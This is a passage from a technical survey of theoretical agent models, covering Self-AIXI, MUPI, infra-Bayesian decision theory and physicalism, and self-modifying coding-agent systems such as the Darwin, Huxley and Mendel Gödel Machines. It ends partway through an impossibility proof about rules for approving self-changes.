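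Kim and Lee removed the need for this condition by making Self-AIXI act at random with a small probability $\tau$. With two actions and $\tau = 0.02$, the agent takes each action with a probability of at least 0.01 at every step, so it follows any given two-step plan at least once in 10,000 attempts on average. It therefore can't stay wrong forever about what happens when it jumps and then swims. Kim and Lee proved that the agent's value eventually stays within a fixed distance of the optimum, and that this distance depends on $\tau$. Their proof still requires a grain of truth. Random actions also carry a risk, since on the island they might make the agent jump in and then sink.

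### MUPI: beliefs about universes that include the agent

In Self-AIXI, an agent's actions affect only its beliefs about its own policy, and its percepts affect only its beliefs about the environment. Therefore, if it meets a copy of itself, its choice gives it no evidence about the copy's choice. Meulemans and colleagues remove this separation in their November 2025 framework, MUPI. A MUPI agent has beliefs about whole universes, each a single rule that generates both the agent's actions and its percepts.

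Joint AIXI also predicts actions and percepts together, but it lacks a grain of truth. MUPI's predictor, the reflective universal inductor, has one because it uses reflective oracles to include the universe containing the agent among its hypotheses. The agent chooses its actions either by planning ahead or, like Self-AIXI, by improving on its own predicted policy. Because of the grain of truth, its predictions converge to the truth along its actual history, even if the world contains other agents that are also learning. Such agents can predict one another without the regress of A predicting B predicting A.

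A universal prior over universes also favours worlds in which agents resemble each other. Suppose a universe contains two agents whose programs are each 1,000 bits long. If the programs are unrelated, describing both takes about 2,000 bits. If they are identical, it takes about 1,020 bits, for one program and perhaps 20 bits of instructions to run it twice. The universe with identical agents has about $2^{980}$ times the prior weight of a universe with any particular unrelated pair, though not necessarily more than all the unrelated pairs together. A prior that treated the two programs as independent would give the identical pair no such advantage.

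Meulemans and colleagues prove more generally that under a universal prior over universes, an agent's policy and its environment always have positive mutual information, so learning about one gives the agent information about the other on average. Agents can be similar because they have a common origin, as with AI systems built from the same base model or animals that share genes, or because they separately found the same solution to a problem.

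### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Resemblance matters most when it affects what an agent should do. Suppose an agent plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma above against a twin that runs a copy of its program, and neither can see or influence the other's choice. Let $q$ be the probability that the twin makes the same choice as the agent, whichever choice that is.

An evidential reasoner rates each action by what it should expect on learning that it has taken it. If it cooperates, it gets 3 when the twin matches and 0 otherwise. If it defects, it gets 1 when the twin matches and 5 otherwise. It therefore cooperates when

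$$3q > q + 5(1-q), \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad q > \tfrac{5}{7} \approx 0.71$$

With $q = 0.9$, cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting 1.4. With $q = 0.6$, the values are 1.8 and 2.6, so the agent defects.

A causal reasoner rates each action only by what it causes. Its choice does not affect its twin, so it uses the same probability $r$ that the twin cooperates for both actions. Cooperating is worth $3r$ and defecting is worth $5r + (1-r) = 1 + 4r$, which is higher for every $r$. Two causal twins therefore defect and get 1 each. The agents of Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano would also defect, because they reason causally and mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of this game.

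The causal objection to cooperating is that the agent's action cannot change the twin's choice. Defecting earns 2 more than cooperating if the twin cooperates, and 1 more if the twin defects. An evidential reasoner gives up this gain so that its own action will be good news about the twin's choice. The same reasoning looks like a mistake in other cases. Suppose a gene causes both an illness and a taste for chewing gum, while the gum itself is harmless. Someone who avoids gum because chewing it would be a sign of the illness does nothing for their health.

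Defenders of evidential reasoning reply that a person who has noticed a craving for gum already has the evidence, and learns nothing more by chewing it. Noticing something beforehand cannot break the link between the choices of exact twins, because the same program produces both. The agent cannot defect while its twin cooperates, so it cannot get the payoff of 5 that tempts the causal reasoner. A causal theorist can accept this and still answer that the game merely rewards agents for a disposition to act irrationally. Meulemans and colleagues argue that evidential reasoning is rational for embedded agents. Their mathematics shows how such agents behave, but it cannot by itself settle which theory of rational choice is correct.

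The evidential case for cooperating is also weaker when the agent is unsure how similar its opponent is. An agent that overestimates $q$ can cooperate with an opponent that resembled it only in the past, and get 0 while the opponent gets 5.

### Embedded equilibria

A Nash equilibrium treats the players' choices as independent, so it cannot describe twins who cooperate for evidential reasons. Meulemans and colleagues define two alternatives. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best response to its beliefs about the universe, including how its actions correlate with those of other agents. In an embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best response given the real similarities between the agents.

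They prove that embedded Bayesian agents with a grain of truth converge to within $\varepsilon$ of a subjective embedded equilibrium. This does not guarantee that similar agents learn to cooperate, because an agent's beliefs about actions it does not take can stay wrong. Suppose two twins have defected in every round so far. Each is confident that defecting again will bring a payoff of 1, but believes that if it cooperated, its twin would do the same with a probability of only 0.2. It therefore expects just $0.2 \times 3 = 0.6$ from cooperating in the next round. If it considers only that round, it keeps defecting and never discovers that cooperating would have brought 3. Whether twins cooperate can therefore depend on their initial beliefs, a weakness they share with AIXI, whose behaviour depends on its prior.

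### When an agent should not trust itself

Wyeth's essay, published in July 2025, describes a closely related agent called self-reflective AIXI. The essay's subtitle, "AEDT w.r.t. rOSI", stands for action evidential decision theory with respect to reflective-oracle Solomonoff induction. The agent predicts its actions and percepts as one sequence, using a mixture $\xi$ over programs that can consult a reflective oracle, and chooses

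$$a_t \in \arg\max_{a}\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t}\gamma_k r_k \;\Big|\; h_{<t}a\Big]$$

As in Self-AIXI, the agent maximises only over its present action and predicts all its later actions instead of assuming they will be optimal.

Wyeth's main reason for this design is that something in the world might interfere with the agent's later choices. In one example, a robot cleans up a nuclear disaster site where radiation in some rooms can flip bits in its memory and make it misbehave. Suppose cleaning such a room is worth 10, but the robot misbehaves 80 per cent of the time and then loses 5, while a safe room is worth 3. AIXI assumes it will act properly this time, so it values the dangerous room at 10 and keeps going back. Self-reflective AIXI learns from its history how it tends to act there, so it values the dangerous room at $0.2 \times 10 - 0.8 \times 5 = -2$ and goes to the safe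 one. Unlike the variant of AIXI that detects tampering, it does not have to recalculate its past choices.

The same uncertainty about its own future actions keeps an agent on the island in "sink or swim". An agent that always trusts its later self cannot plan for radiation, but one that predicts its later self may distrust it without good reason. Wyeth suspects that this kind of trade-off is unavoidable.

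Wyeth tried to prove that the problem disappears when self-trust is strong enough, but later noted that the proof is broken. The theorem stated that the agent behaves nearly optimally if its beliefs about its environment and its own policy are close enough to the truth. The proof fails because the agent may underestimate the value of actions it does not take, and Wyeth now doubts that the theorem is true as stated. So there is no proof that self-reflective AIXI performs as well as AIXI in worlds where nothing interferes with its choices.

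It is also unclear how much a joint prediction of actions and percepts adds. Wyeth shows that with reflective oracles, the joint mixture and Self-AIXI's pair of separate mixtures give every history the same probability up to a constant factor. Self-AIXI can therefore learn from experience that its actions and its surroundings are connected, even though it starts by treating them as independent. But the constant may be very large, and the two agents can still disagree about actions they have rarely taken. When an agent with little experience plays a single round against a twin, its starting assumption could determine whether it cooperates.

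Another open question is whether self-reflective AIXI would still estimate the value of unlikely actions sensibly after reading its own source code. It would presumably become almost certain of its next action, and would then have to evaluate alternatives that it considers extremely unlikely. Joint AIXI also faces this milder form of the five-dollar problem.

### What these agents still cannot model

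All these agents need unlimited computation, and there is no useful limit on how long their approximations take to converge. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor acknowledged in 2015 that the real world contains no reflective oracles, and that real systems will have to predict each other while uncertain about mathematical facts. Wyeth warns that a theory of unbounded embedded agents risks being a "theory of nothing", because any agent inside a computationally bounded universe is also bounded. Wyeth also no longer expects AIXI theory to deal directly with bounded rationality, since an agent with that much computing power would never need a calculator or a notepad.

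The agents can represent some kinds of self-modification. Self-reflective AIXI could judge an action that overwrites its program the same way it judges a radioactive room, by predicting how it would behave afterwards. In principle it could learn to avoid damaging changes, or to accept a trade with Soares's Omega, which rewards a robot for running different code. But with unlimited computation it would gain nothing from a faster successor, and Wyeth and Hutter leave recursive self-improvement as an open research question.

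## Infra-Bayesian agents: acting when no hypothesis describes the whole world

Reflective oracles let an agent hold a true hypothesis about a world that contains other agents as capable as itself, but no real computer has one. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020, assume that an agent is smaller than its world and will never have a complete, correct description of it. In their theory, a hypothesis may cover only part of the world. A household robot might have fixed probabilities for how its own arm moves and how objects fall, but only loose limits on what the people in the room will do. The agent chooses the action that does best in the worst case its hypothesis allows.

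### Sets of probabilities

In the notation of Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, a hypothesis $M$ gives each action $a$ a set $M(a)$ of probability distributions over outcomes $o$. The set must be closed and convex, which means that it contains its limit points and every mixture of its members. An agent that knows $M$ chooses

$$a^* = \arg\max_a\; \min_{\mu \in M(a)} \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \mu}\big[r(a,o)\big]$$

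If every set has just one member, this is ordinary maximisation of expected reward. Kosoy (2024) points out in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* that requiring the sets to be convex loses no generality. The expected reward of a mixture lies between those of its components, so adding mixtures never changes the worst case.

Suppose one action gives a certain reward of 0.4, and all an infra-Bayesian agent knows about another is that its expected reward lies between 0.3 and 0.9. The worst cases are 0.4 and 0.3, so the agent takes the first action. A Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over the interval would value the second action at 0.6 and take it. The infra-Bayesian agent gets 0.5 less per step on average than the Bayesian agent if the second action's expected reward is 0.9, and only 0.1 more if it is 0.3.

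This looks overcautious, but whether it is depends on why the agent has no probabilities within the interval. If an opponent sets the payoff after studying the agent, an average over the interval is meaningless. But if there is no such opponent, the rule gives up a lot for little protection. Raising the lower limit from 0.3 to 0.45 reverses the decision, so the choice of set matters, and somebody has to make it, as with a Bayesian prior.

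*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working agent of this kind and measures how much reward it gives up by being cautious. In the test, one of two arms gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In risky worlds, the better arm also occasionally causes a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which arm is better, but none to whether the world is risky.

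When 99 per cent of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 9.6, exactly the same as that of a Bayesian agent with the correct prior. A Bayesian agent that assumed only 1 per cent were risky had a median regret of about 610. When 99 per cent of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, equivalent to choosing the worse arm 99 times at a loss of 0.4 each time, while a Bayesian agent with the correct prior had a median regret of 0.4. The infra-Bayesian agent therefore avoids the large losses that a badly wrong prior can cause, but when most worlds are safe it does much worse than a Bayesian agent with the correct prior.

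### Learning a law for every second bit

So far the agent has had a single hypothesis. A learning agent has many, and each may leave different things open. Consider a hypothesis about an endless sequence of bits $x_1, x_2, \dots$ which states only that each even-numbered bit copies the bit before it:

$$M = \big\{P : P(x_{2n} = x_{2n-1}) = 1 \text{ for every } n\big\}$$

The set contains every distribution that obeys the law, whether the odd bits come from coin flips, an uncomputable process, an opponent or anything else. Solomonoff's mixture has no such hypothesis, because each of its programs must also assign probabilities to the odd bits. Wyeth and Hutter used the same law to show that joint AIXI can fail to learn a simple environment.

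Suppose the agent earns 1 for a correct prediction, 0 for a wrong one and 0.6 for passing. On an odd bit, any definite guess could be wrong and a coin flip is right only half the time, so passing guarantees the most. On an even bit, an agent that knows the law is guaranteed 1, so it can count on 1.6 for every two bits. An agent that starts without knowing the law has learned it once its average reward reaches that level, even if it never predicts an odd bit.

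If the agent begins with 1,000 candidate rules for the even bits, it can pass on every odd bit and follow the majority of the remaining rules on every even bit. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining rules, so the agent makes at most nine mistakes, however long the sequence.

Appel and Kosoy define this kind of success for any set of hypotheses. An environment $\nu$ is consistent with $M$, written $\nu \models M$, if after every history its probabilities for the next outcome belong to $M(a)$. The regret of policy $\pi$ over $T$ steps is

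$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, M, T) = \max_{\nu \models M}\Big(T \max_a \min_{\mu \in M(a)} \mathbb{E}_\mu[r] \;-\; \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big]\Big)$$

This notion of regret compares the agent's reward with the reward that $M$ guarantees, which may be much less than the agent could have earned with full knowledge of $\nu$. Kosoy acknowledges that the notion is weaker because it rests on so few assumptions.

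The definition also partly answers the objection about caution. Several hypotheses can be true of the same world, and an agent with low regret on all of them must do about as well as the most favourable true one guarantees. If the agent in the earlier example also had a hypothesis that the second action always gives a reward of at least 0.7, and that hypothesis were true, it would eventually have to get about 0.7 per step, so it couldn't keep taking the safe 0.4. The agent stays cautious only about regularities that none of its hypotheses describes.

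The agent still needs some grain of truth among its hypotheses. A hypothesis that allows anything is always true, but it guarantees nothing useful. The hope is that a small agent can find a true hypothesis that is also informative. Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* (2025) describes one way to get such hypotheses: merge many detailed states of the world into a few coarse ones and leave the transitions between them uncertain. The agent ignores the details and still has a guarantee about its performance in the full world.

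### Updating without forgetting the other branch

After seeing a green light, a Bayesian agent can discard its beliefs about what would have followed a red one, but an agent that plans for the worst case can't, because what would have happened after red affects which case is worst. Suppose a light turns green or red with equal probability, and the agent chooses A or B if it turns green. The agent considers two worlds, P and Q, without assigning probabilities to them.

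| | World P | World Q |
|---|---|---|
| Green, agent chooses A | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Green, agent chooses B | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Red | 0 | 1 |

Before the light changes, planning to choose A is worth 0.4 in P and 0.6 in Q, so it guarantees 0.4. Planning to choose B is worth 0.25 in P and 0.75 in Q, so it guarantees only 0.25. The agent therefore plans to choose A. The light then turns green. If the agent simply conditions each world on the green light, the worst case for A is 0.2 and the worst case for B is 0.5, so it abandons its plan and chooses B.

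Infra-Bayesian updating prevents this reversal by storing an extra number with each distribution. Each member of the set is a pair $(\lambda\mu, b)$, where $\mu$ is a distribution, $\lambda$ is its scale and $b$ is the value already settled on branches that did not occur. The pair gives a utility function $g$ the value $\lambda\mathbb{E}_\mu[g] + b$. When the agent observes an event $L$, written as a function that is 1 where the event holds and 0 elsewhere, the update is

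$$(\lambda\mu,\; b)\;\mapsto\;\big(\lambda\mu L,\;\; b + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[(1-L)\,g]\big)$$

After green, P has an offset of 0 and Q an offset of 0.5, the value the red branch contributed. A is then worth 0.4 in P and 0.6 in Q, as before, and the agent keeps to its plan. A final rescaling affects all options equally. With only one distribution, the offset is the same for every action and the update reduces to Bayes' rule.

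An agent that sees a green light should still care what red would have yielded, because P is the world in which red yields nothing. The plan had to protect the agent in P, and it does so only if the agent carries it out. Unlike a Bayesian agent's beliefs, this agent's beliefs after an observation depend on its utility function, because $g$ appears in the update.

Infra-Bayesian agents keep track of the value of branches they did not observe. This also connects the theory to updateless decision theory, whose agents pay Omega even after losing the coin toss. Gelb's sequence shows that infra-Bayesian agents behave optimally in repeated versions of the coin-toss problem and of Newcomb's problem. The general theorem requires pseudocausality, which roughly means that outcomes do not depend on what the agent would do in situations it never reaches.

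In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts money in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave a second, open box alone. If the predictor can put \$10 in the closed box and the open one holds \$1, taking only the closed box is better when the predictor is more than 55 per cent accurate. The agent that Aryal and colleagues built switches to taking only the closed box at that threshold. But they gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so the experiment confirms that the agent can calculate the best policy but doesn't test whether it can learn one.

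### Regret bounds and the computation they need

The theorems mostly concern bandit problems, where the actions are called "arms" and each round starts afresh. In a 2024 thesis, Kosoy proved that for a large class of linear problems, regret over $N$ rounds grows roughly as $\sqrt{N}$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, regret over a million rounds is about 1,000, or 0.001 per round.

In one of Kosoy's examples, a city sets its traffic lights each day. Residents make a fixed but unknown average number of leisure trips, to the beach or the cinema. How they divide the trips may depend on the weather, the films showing or the lights themselves. The algorithm learns the average number of trips and treats the division as if an adversary chose it. A standard bandit method would have to assume that the division follows a fixed distribution, or that rewards depend on the light settings in some regular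 way.

Appel and Kosoy then developed a general theory based on a coefficient that measures how much reward an agent must risk when it can't yet tell some hypotheses apart. If the coefficient shrinks fast enough as the agent's estimates improve, and accurate estimation is possible, regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, $T$. If it shrinks too slowly, no algorithm can achieve a regret bound of the form $T^p$ with $p < 1$.

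They also extended the results from bandits to tasks with $S$ states and $A$ actions that restart after every $H$ steps. Over $T$ episodes, regret is at most of order $H\sqrt{S^3 A T}$, up to logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew as $T^{2/3}$. But their algorithm takes too much computation to be practical, which is a serious drawback in a theory for agents smaller than their world.

*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gave the first fast algorithm. It keeps a region of average outcomes it treats as possible, and picks the arm with the best worst case in that region. If the arm's average outcome falls clearly outside the region, the algorithm enlarges the region and picks again. Each enlargement increases the region's volume by at least a constant factor, so only a few can occur. The algorithm is optimistic about which law holds and pessimistic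 about whatever the law leaves open. Kosoy and Pathak's bound was of order $T^{2/3}$ until the AI model GPT-6 Astra improved it to $\sqrt{T}$, which is the best possible up to logarithmic factors.

The fast algorithm works when the arms and the outcomes each form a ball and the laws are linear. Any of three small changes makes the problem NP-hard, so that it probably has no fast algorithm: letting the outcomes form a simplex (the shape made by the probabilities of finitely many events), letting the arms form a general polytope, or making the equations slightly more complicated. In these cases even finding the best arm for a known law is hard. Kosoy and Pathak also found a problem where finding the best arm is easy but learning the law is still hard. An agent can therefore have room to store its partial hypotheses but not enough computing power to use them.

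### Physicalism: finding oneself in the world

The hypotheses so far still describe what the agent will observe after each action, so they take the agent's place in the world for granted. The laws of physics do not refer to cameras or motors, so a dualistic hypothesis has to add "bridge rules" that state which physical events count as the agent's percepts and actions. Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2021) argues that this gives the agent's senses too much importance. For example, a rule that physics changes when every camera pixel goes black is extremely complicated in terms of fundamental physics, but takes few extra bits to state in terms of percepts. An agent like AIXI therefore gives significant weight to the idea that a towel over its camera might alter the laws of nature.

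A physicalist hypothesis $\Theta$ concerns two things together, the state of the physical world $\phi$ and the outputs $y$ of all the programs the agent cares about. The agent needs to be uncertain about $y$ because it can't run every program. A construction called the bridge transform then works out which programs the physical world is running. It adds a set $\alpha$ of possible outputs that are compatible with the physical facts. Leaving probabilities aside, the rule is

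$$(y,\alpha,\phi)\ \text{is allowed} \iff y \in \alpha\ \text{ and }\ (y',\phi) \in \Theta\ \text{ for every } y' \in \alpha$$

The universe runs a program if every member of $\alpha$ gives it the same output. Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1, and a lamp is on exactly when the output is 1. If the lamp is on, an output of 0 is incompatible with the facts, so $\alpha$ contains only 1 and the universe runs the program. If the lamp would be on whatever the output, $\alpha$ may contain both values, and the universe need not depend on the program at all.

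The construction requires sets of probabilities. If the agent were already certain that the output is 1, the rule would count the program as running everywhere, because no other output would be possible. Ordinary probabilities have the same effect, so a Bayesian version would conclude that nearly every program is always running.

The agent's own source code is one of the programs. The agent exists wherever the physical facts depend on that code's output, so nobody has to tell it where it is. To evaluate a policy, the agent considers only the possibilities in which its code follows that policy on every history it actually experiences, and scores the policy by the worst case among them.

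The agent's utility also depends on which programs run and what they output, which leads to the strongest objection. If the rule allows some $\alpha$, it also allows every smaller set that contains $y$, so the agent can never exclude the possibility that everything is running. If the agent disliked some computation, that computation would be running in the worst case whatever the agent did. Kosoy and Appel therefore require that running more programs never lowers the agent's utility. It follows that the destruction of the universe is the worst possible outcome, and that adding a separate world full of suffering can't be bad overall. In a discussion of the paper, a reader asked how such a theory could describe people, who can imagine fates worse than death, and Kosoy replied, "I don't know."

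*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) removes the condition by using a different bridge transform. Roughly, the new transform starts from the largest allowed sets $\alpha$, so a program counts as running only if the physical facts require it. In the example of the always-on lamp, the program does not count as running. The agent can then have a reason to prevent a computation, because the worst case no longer always includes that computation.

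Physicalism has no regret bounds yet and few worked applications. One application is *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which calls the framework "still somewhat tentative". Physicalism also has no obvious counterpart of AIXI. Kosoy and Appel define a score for an agent's source code, based on the share of randomly drawn policies that would do at least as well. If one in 1,024 would, the score is 10 bits. But no agent can have an infinite score, so the definition does not single out an ideal agent.

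### An agent that changes itself

Partial hypotheses suit the problem of trusting a successor, because an agent can believe that a new program will earn at least 0.7 per task without predicting any of its choices. The agent also does not have to prove that the successor's reasoning is sound, as a Gödel machine would. It can treat the old and new programs as two arms of a bandit and learn which is better, provided that it can always switch back.

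The regret bounds assume that the agent chooses again in the next round with the same options. A permanent rewrite breaks this assumption because a bad successor may not be able to do so. The agent must therefore apply the worst-case rule to what it already believes. If its present program earns 0.6 and it knows only that the new one will earn between 0 and 0.9, it refuses the change. To accept, it needs a true hypothesis that guarantees more than 0.6, and it can't safely obtain one by trying the rewrite.

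Consistent updating removes one reason for self-modification. In the example with the light, an agent that conditioned each world separately would want to rewrite itself beforehand so that it would still choose A after green. An agent that stores the offset will choose A without rewriting itself.

A physicalist agent can also represent a rewrite of its code as a physical event that changes which programs the world runs. Whether it favours the rewrite depends on its utility function. If it values only the experiences of its present source code, a faster program with different code contributes nothing, and being replaced is equivalent to dying. To favour the rewrite, it would have to value computations that its successor also runs. Even then, the theory has no theorem about when greater speed is worth the risk of a rewrite.

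## Self-modification judged by tests: the Darwin Gödel Machine and the limits of any approval rule

In practice, programs that rewrite themselves test each change by running the new version on a set of tasks and checking its score, without a proof or a worst-case guarantee. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built the best-known system of this kind, described in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. They replaced the Gödel machine's proofs with tests because they thought it impossible in practice to prove that a change to a complex AI system will help. For example, a testing tool that suits one setup may confuse an agent that works with another.

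### An archive of coding agents

The Darwin Gödel Machine produces coding agents. Each consists of a language model and a scaffold, the code around the model that contains its prompts, tools and workflow. The agents can rewrite only the scaffold. The language model, the tests and the procedure for choosing which agent to modify next stay the same.

The first agent has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The system then goes through these steps 80 times:

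1. It picks a parent from an archive of all earlier agents that still work.
2. A language model reads the parent's record on a task it failed and proposes a general improvement.
3. The parent makes this change in a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts a set of coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, gives the rule for picking a parent. An agent with score $s$ and $c$ children has the weight

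$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(s-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+c}$$

An agent that solves 50 per cent of its tasks starts with about ten times the weight of one that solves 20 per cent. Once the stronger agent has ten children, its weight is slightly lower than that of the weaker agent if the weaker one has no children, so the system also tries agents with few children.

The main test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. Testing every agent on all of them would have cost too much, so Zhang and colleagues gave each agent 10 tasks, then another 50 if it could still edit code, and 200 in all if it was among the strongest. On these subsets, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the model, the best agent's score rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent. A separate run used Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, and raised the score on the full set from 14.2 to 30.7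 per cent.

A human engineer might have made the same changes. One let the agent replace a specific piece of text instead of a whole file. Another had it make several attempts at a task and ask a model to choose the best. The changes also helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model not used in the run, which solved 19.0 per cent of 200 tasks with the first scaffold and 59.5 per cent with the final one.

Two comparison runs did worse on SWE-bench. When the first agent made all the changes to its descendants, the best score was 39 per cent. When there was no archive and each working agent replaced the one before it, the best score was 23 per cent. An archive helps because a useful change may build on one that lowered the score, and the line that led to the best agent included two such drops.

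### Do the edits fix what went wrong?

The higher score does not show that the agents learn from their mistakes. He used the system's public logs to test whether they do. For each edit, the system usually picks one of the parent's failed tasks at random. If the edit responds to that failure, the new agent should solve that task more often than it solves the parent's other failed tasks.

The modifications did not repair the failures that prompted them more often than they repaired other failures. Of the 145 modifications that He could use, 12 repaired the failure that had prompted them, compared with an expected 16.4 if the choice of failure made no difference. The repair rate was 8.3 per cent for the chosen failures and 11.6 per cent for the others. This difference could be due to chance, but the test had about a 90 per cent probability of detecting an 8-point advantage for the chosen failures.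 On SWE-bench, a typical edit repaired about 7 tasks out of 58 and broke about 6.

Selection could still produce a rising score from such edits. He estimates that the standard deviation of their real effects is about 6.4 points. If the average effect were zero, the best of 20 edits to one agent would be about 12 points better than its parent, and the next round could start from there. In simulations with an average effect of zero, the median best score after a full run was 51 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for the real system. The simulations used settings taken from the same runs, so they show only that selection among undirected changes would be enough to produce the rise.

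A reasonable objection to reading too much into the 12 repairs is that the system asks for general improvements, and a change that removes a cause common to all failures would repair the chosen task no more often than the others. He accepts this, but also found that feedback can direct an edit under controlled conditions. When a small model, Qwen3-4B, revised its own instructions, showing it the chosen failure raised the repair rate by 20 points compared with showing it a similar one. With Phi-4-mini, the gain was 7 points and not statistically significant. Repairing the chosen failure did not reliably improve results on new tasks.

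Recursive self-improvement requires that improved agents be better at improving themselves. Zhang and colleagues assume that agents that are better at coding meet this requirement, since self-improvement is also a coding task. In the logs, however, agents that were better at coding did not make better edits. Agents that edited themselves did produce working successors more often than the fixed first agent did, which may explain part of the gap between 50 and 39 per cent.

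### Later designs

If a high score is a poor guide to how good an agent's descendants will be, the system should choose parents differently. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, rate an agent by the results of its whole family:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CMP}}(a) = \frac{n_s(a)}{n_s(a)+n_f(a)}$$

Here $n_s(a)$ and $n_f(a)$ count the tasks that agent $a$ and all its descendants have passed and failed. Suppose A passes 30 of 60 tasks and its two children pass 24 each, while B passes 27 and its two children pass 33 each. A scores higher than B, but A and its children have passed 43 per cent of their tasks, compared with 52 per cent for B and its children, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine is more likely to extend B. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, this rating had a 0.78 correlation with the best result among an agent's descendants, compared with 0.29 for the Darwin Gödel Machine's rating.

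Both systems then started from the same agent, which solved 40.0 per cent of those tasks. After 800 task attempts, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent solved 56.7 per cent and the Darwin Gödel Machine's 53.3 per cent. That is a difference of two tasks, 34 against 32. The saving in computation is the clearer result, since the Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 processor hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine used 1,231.

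*Huxley-Gödel Machine* also contains a theorem that a system with perfect knowledge of each family's future could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. But the theorem assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that tests can start afresh each time and that proofs use no resources. The original Gödel machine was meant to handle the difficulties of having only one life and losing reward while it searches for proofs.

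*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds to the kinds of evidence on which an edit can be based. Besides a single failure, the editor may receive the same agent's work on two tasks, or the work of an agent from another family on the same task. With the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 200 task attempts, the score on 60 SWE-bench tasks rose from 68.3 to 78.3 per cent, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine scored 73.3 per cent. On 60 Polyglot tasks it rose from 50.8 to 93.2 per cent, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine scored 77.9 per cent. Without the comparisons between families, the Polyglot score was 74.6 per cent. This suggests that better evidence leads to better edits, although Liu and colleagues acknowledge that cost limited how often they could repeat the runs.

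| System | Language model | SWE-bench Verified tasks | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Staged, up to 200 | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini | 60 | 40.0% | 56.7% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | GPT-5 mini | All 500 | 53.2% | 61.4% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 60 | 68.3% | 78.3% |

The rows differ in model, test set and starting point, so the last column cannot be used to rank the systems. Darzi, Balija and He (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, made a more controlled comparison, with twelve runs per method, equal numbers of tests and a final score on tasks not used in the search. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's way of choosing parents raised the Polyglot score from 57.4 to 64.0 per cent. Their own method, which predicts the value of an edit from its text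 before running it, reached 65.2 per cent. With GPT-4o, the two methods raised the score from 22.0 per cent to 25.7 and 28.4 per cent respectively. These gains are much smaller than the first system's 30-point gain, but that system had started from a deliberately simple scaffold.

In all these systems, people wrote the procedure that turns test results into instructions for the next change. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues made that procedure editable too in *Hyperagents* (2026). A hyperagent is one program with two parts, a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that rewrites both parts. On the full Polyglot set it improved from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent, about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine. It also improved at tasks other than coding. Its accuracy at predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers rose from 0 to 71 per cent, compared with 63 per cent for an existing system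 designed by people. The starting figure is misleading, because the first agent failed to answer in the required format.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the meta agent had become better at making improvements. They took meta agents that had developed on paper review and robot training, froze them, and had them build an agent for grading mathematical proofs. After 50 attempts the best agents reached a median accuracy of 63 per cent, while the original meta agent stayed at 0 with the same number of attempts. Transferring the meta agent without its task agent worked almost as well (62 per cent). The transferred meta agents had written themselves a memory of past results and a tool for tracking performance.

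This is the best evidence so far that a program can improve its own method of improvement, but the advantage seems to be a head start. When both versions could keep rewriting themselves for 200 attempts, the transferred one reached 64 per cent and the original 61 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues say that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement. The language model, the tests and, in the main experiments, the choice of parents all stayed fixed.

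The fixed model also limits how much an agent can improve by rewriting its own scaffold. In *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, Zhou (2026) had a frozen DeepSeek model rewrite the scaffold it used to play text-based games. Progress rose by 39 points in BabyAI, a set of simple navigation tasks, and by 15 in MiniHack, but not at all in the much harder NetHack. Zhou's explanation is that a new scaffold cannot supply abilities the model lacks, and that NetHack rewards the player too rarely for the search to have a basis for choosing between scaffolds.

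Better models come from a different process, in which people and many AI agents build a new model together and their laboratory decides whether to use it. AI systems now write most of the code at the leading laboratories and carry out more and more of the research, but this is not an agent rewriting itself.

### Why no automatic rule can be right every time

Every system that changes itself needs a rule for accepting changes. Ideally, the rule would always reach a decision, and would accept every real improvement and nothing else. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that no program can do all of this. The result covers every automatic rule, whereas the Löbian obstacle concerns only rules that rely on proofs.

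The proof needs only a simple measure of quality. Let $J(p) = 1$ if program $p$ halts and outputs 1 on input 0, and $J(p) = 0$ otherwise. A change from $p$ to $q$ is an improvement if $J(q) > J(p)$. Suppose that a program $V(p,q)$ always halts and accepts exactly the improvements.

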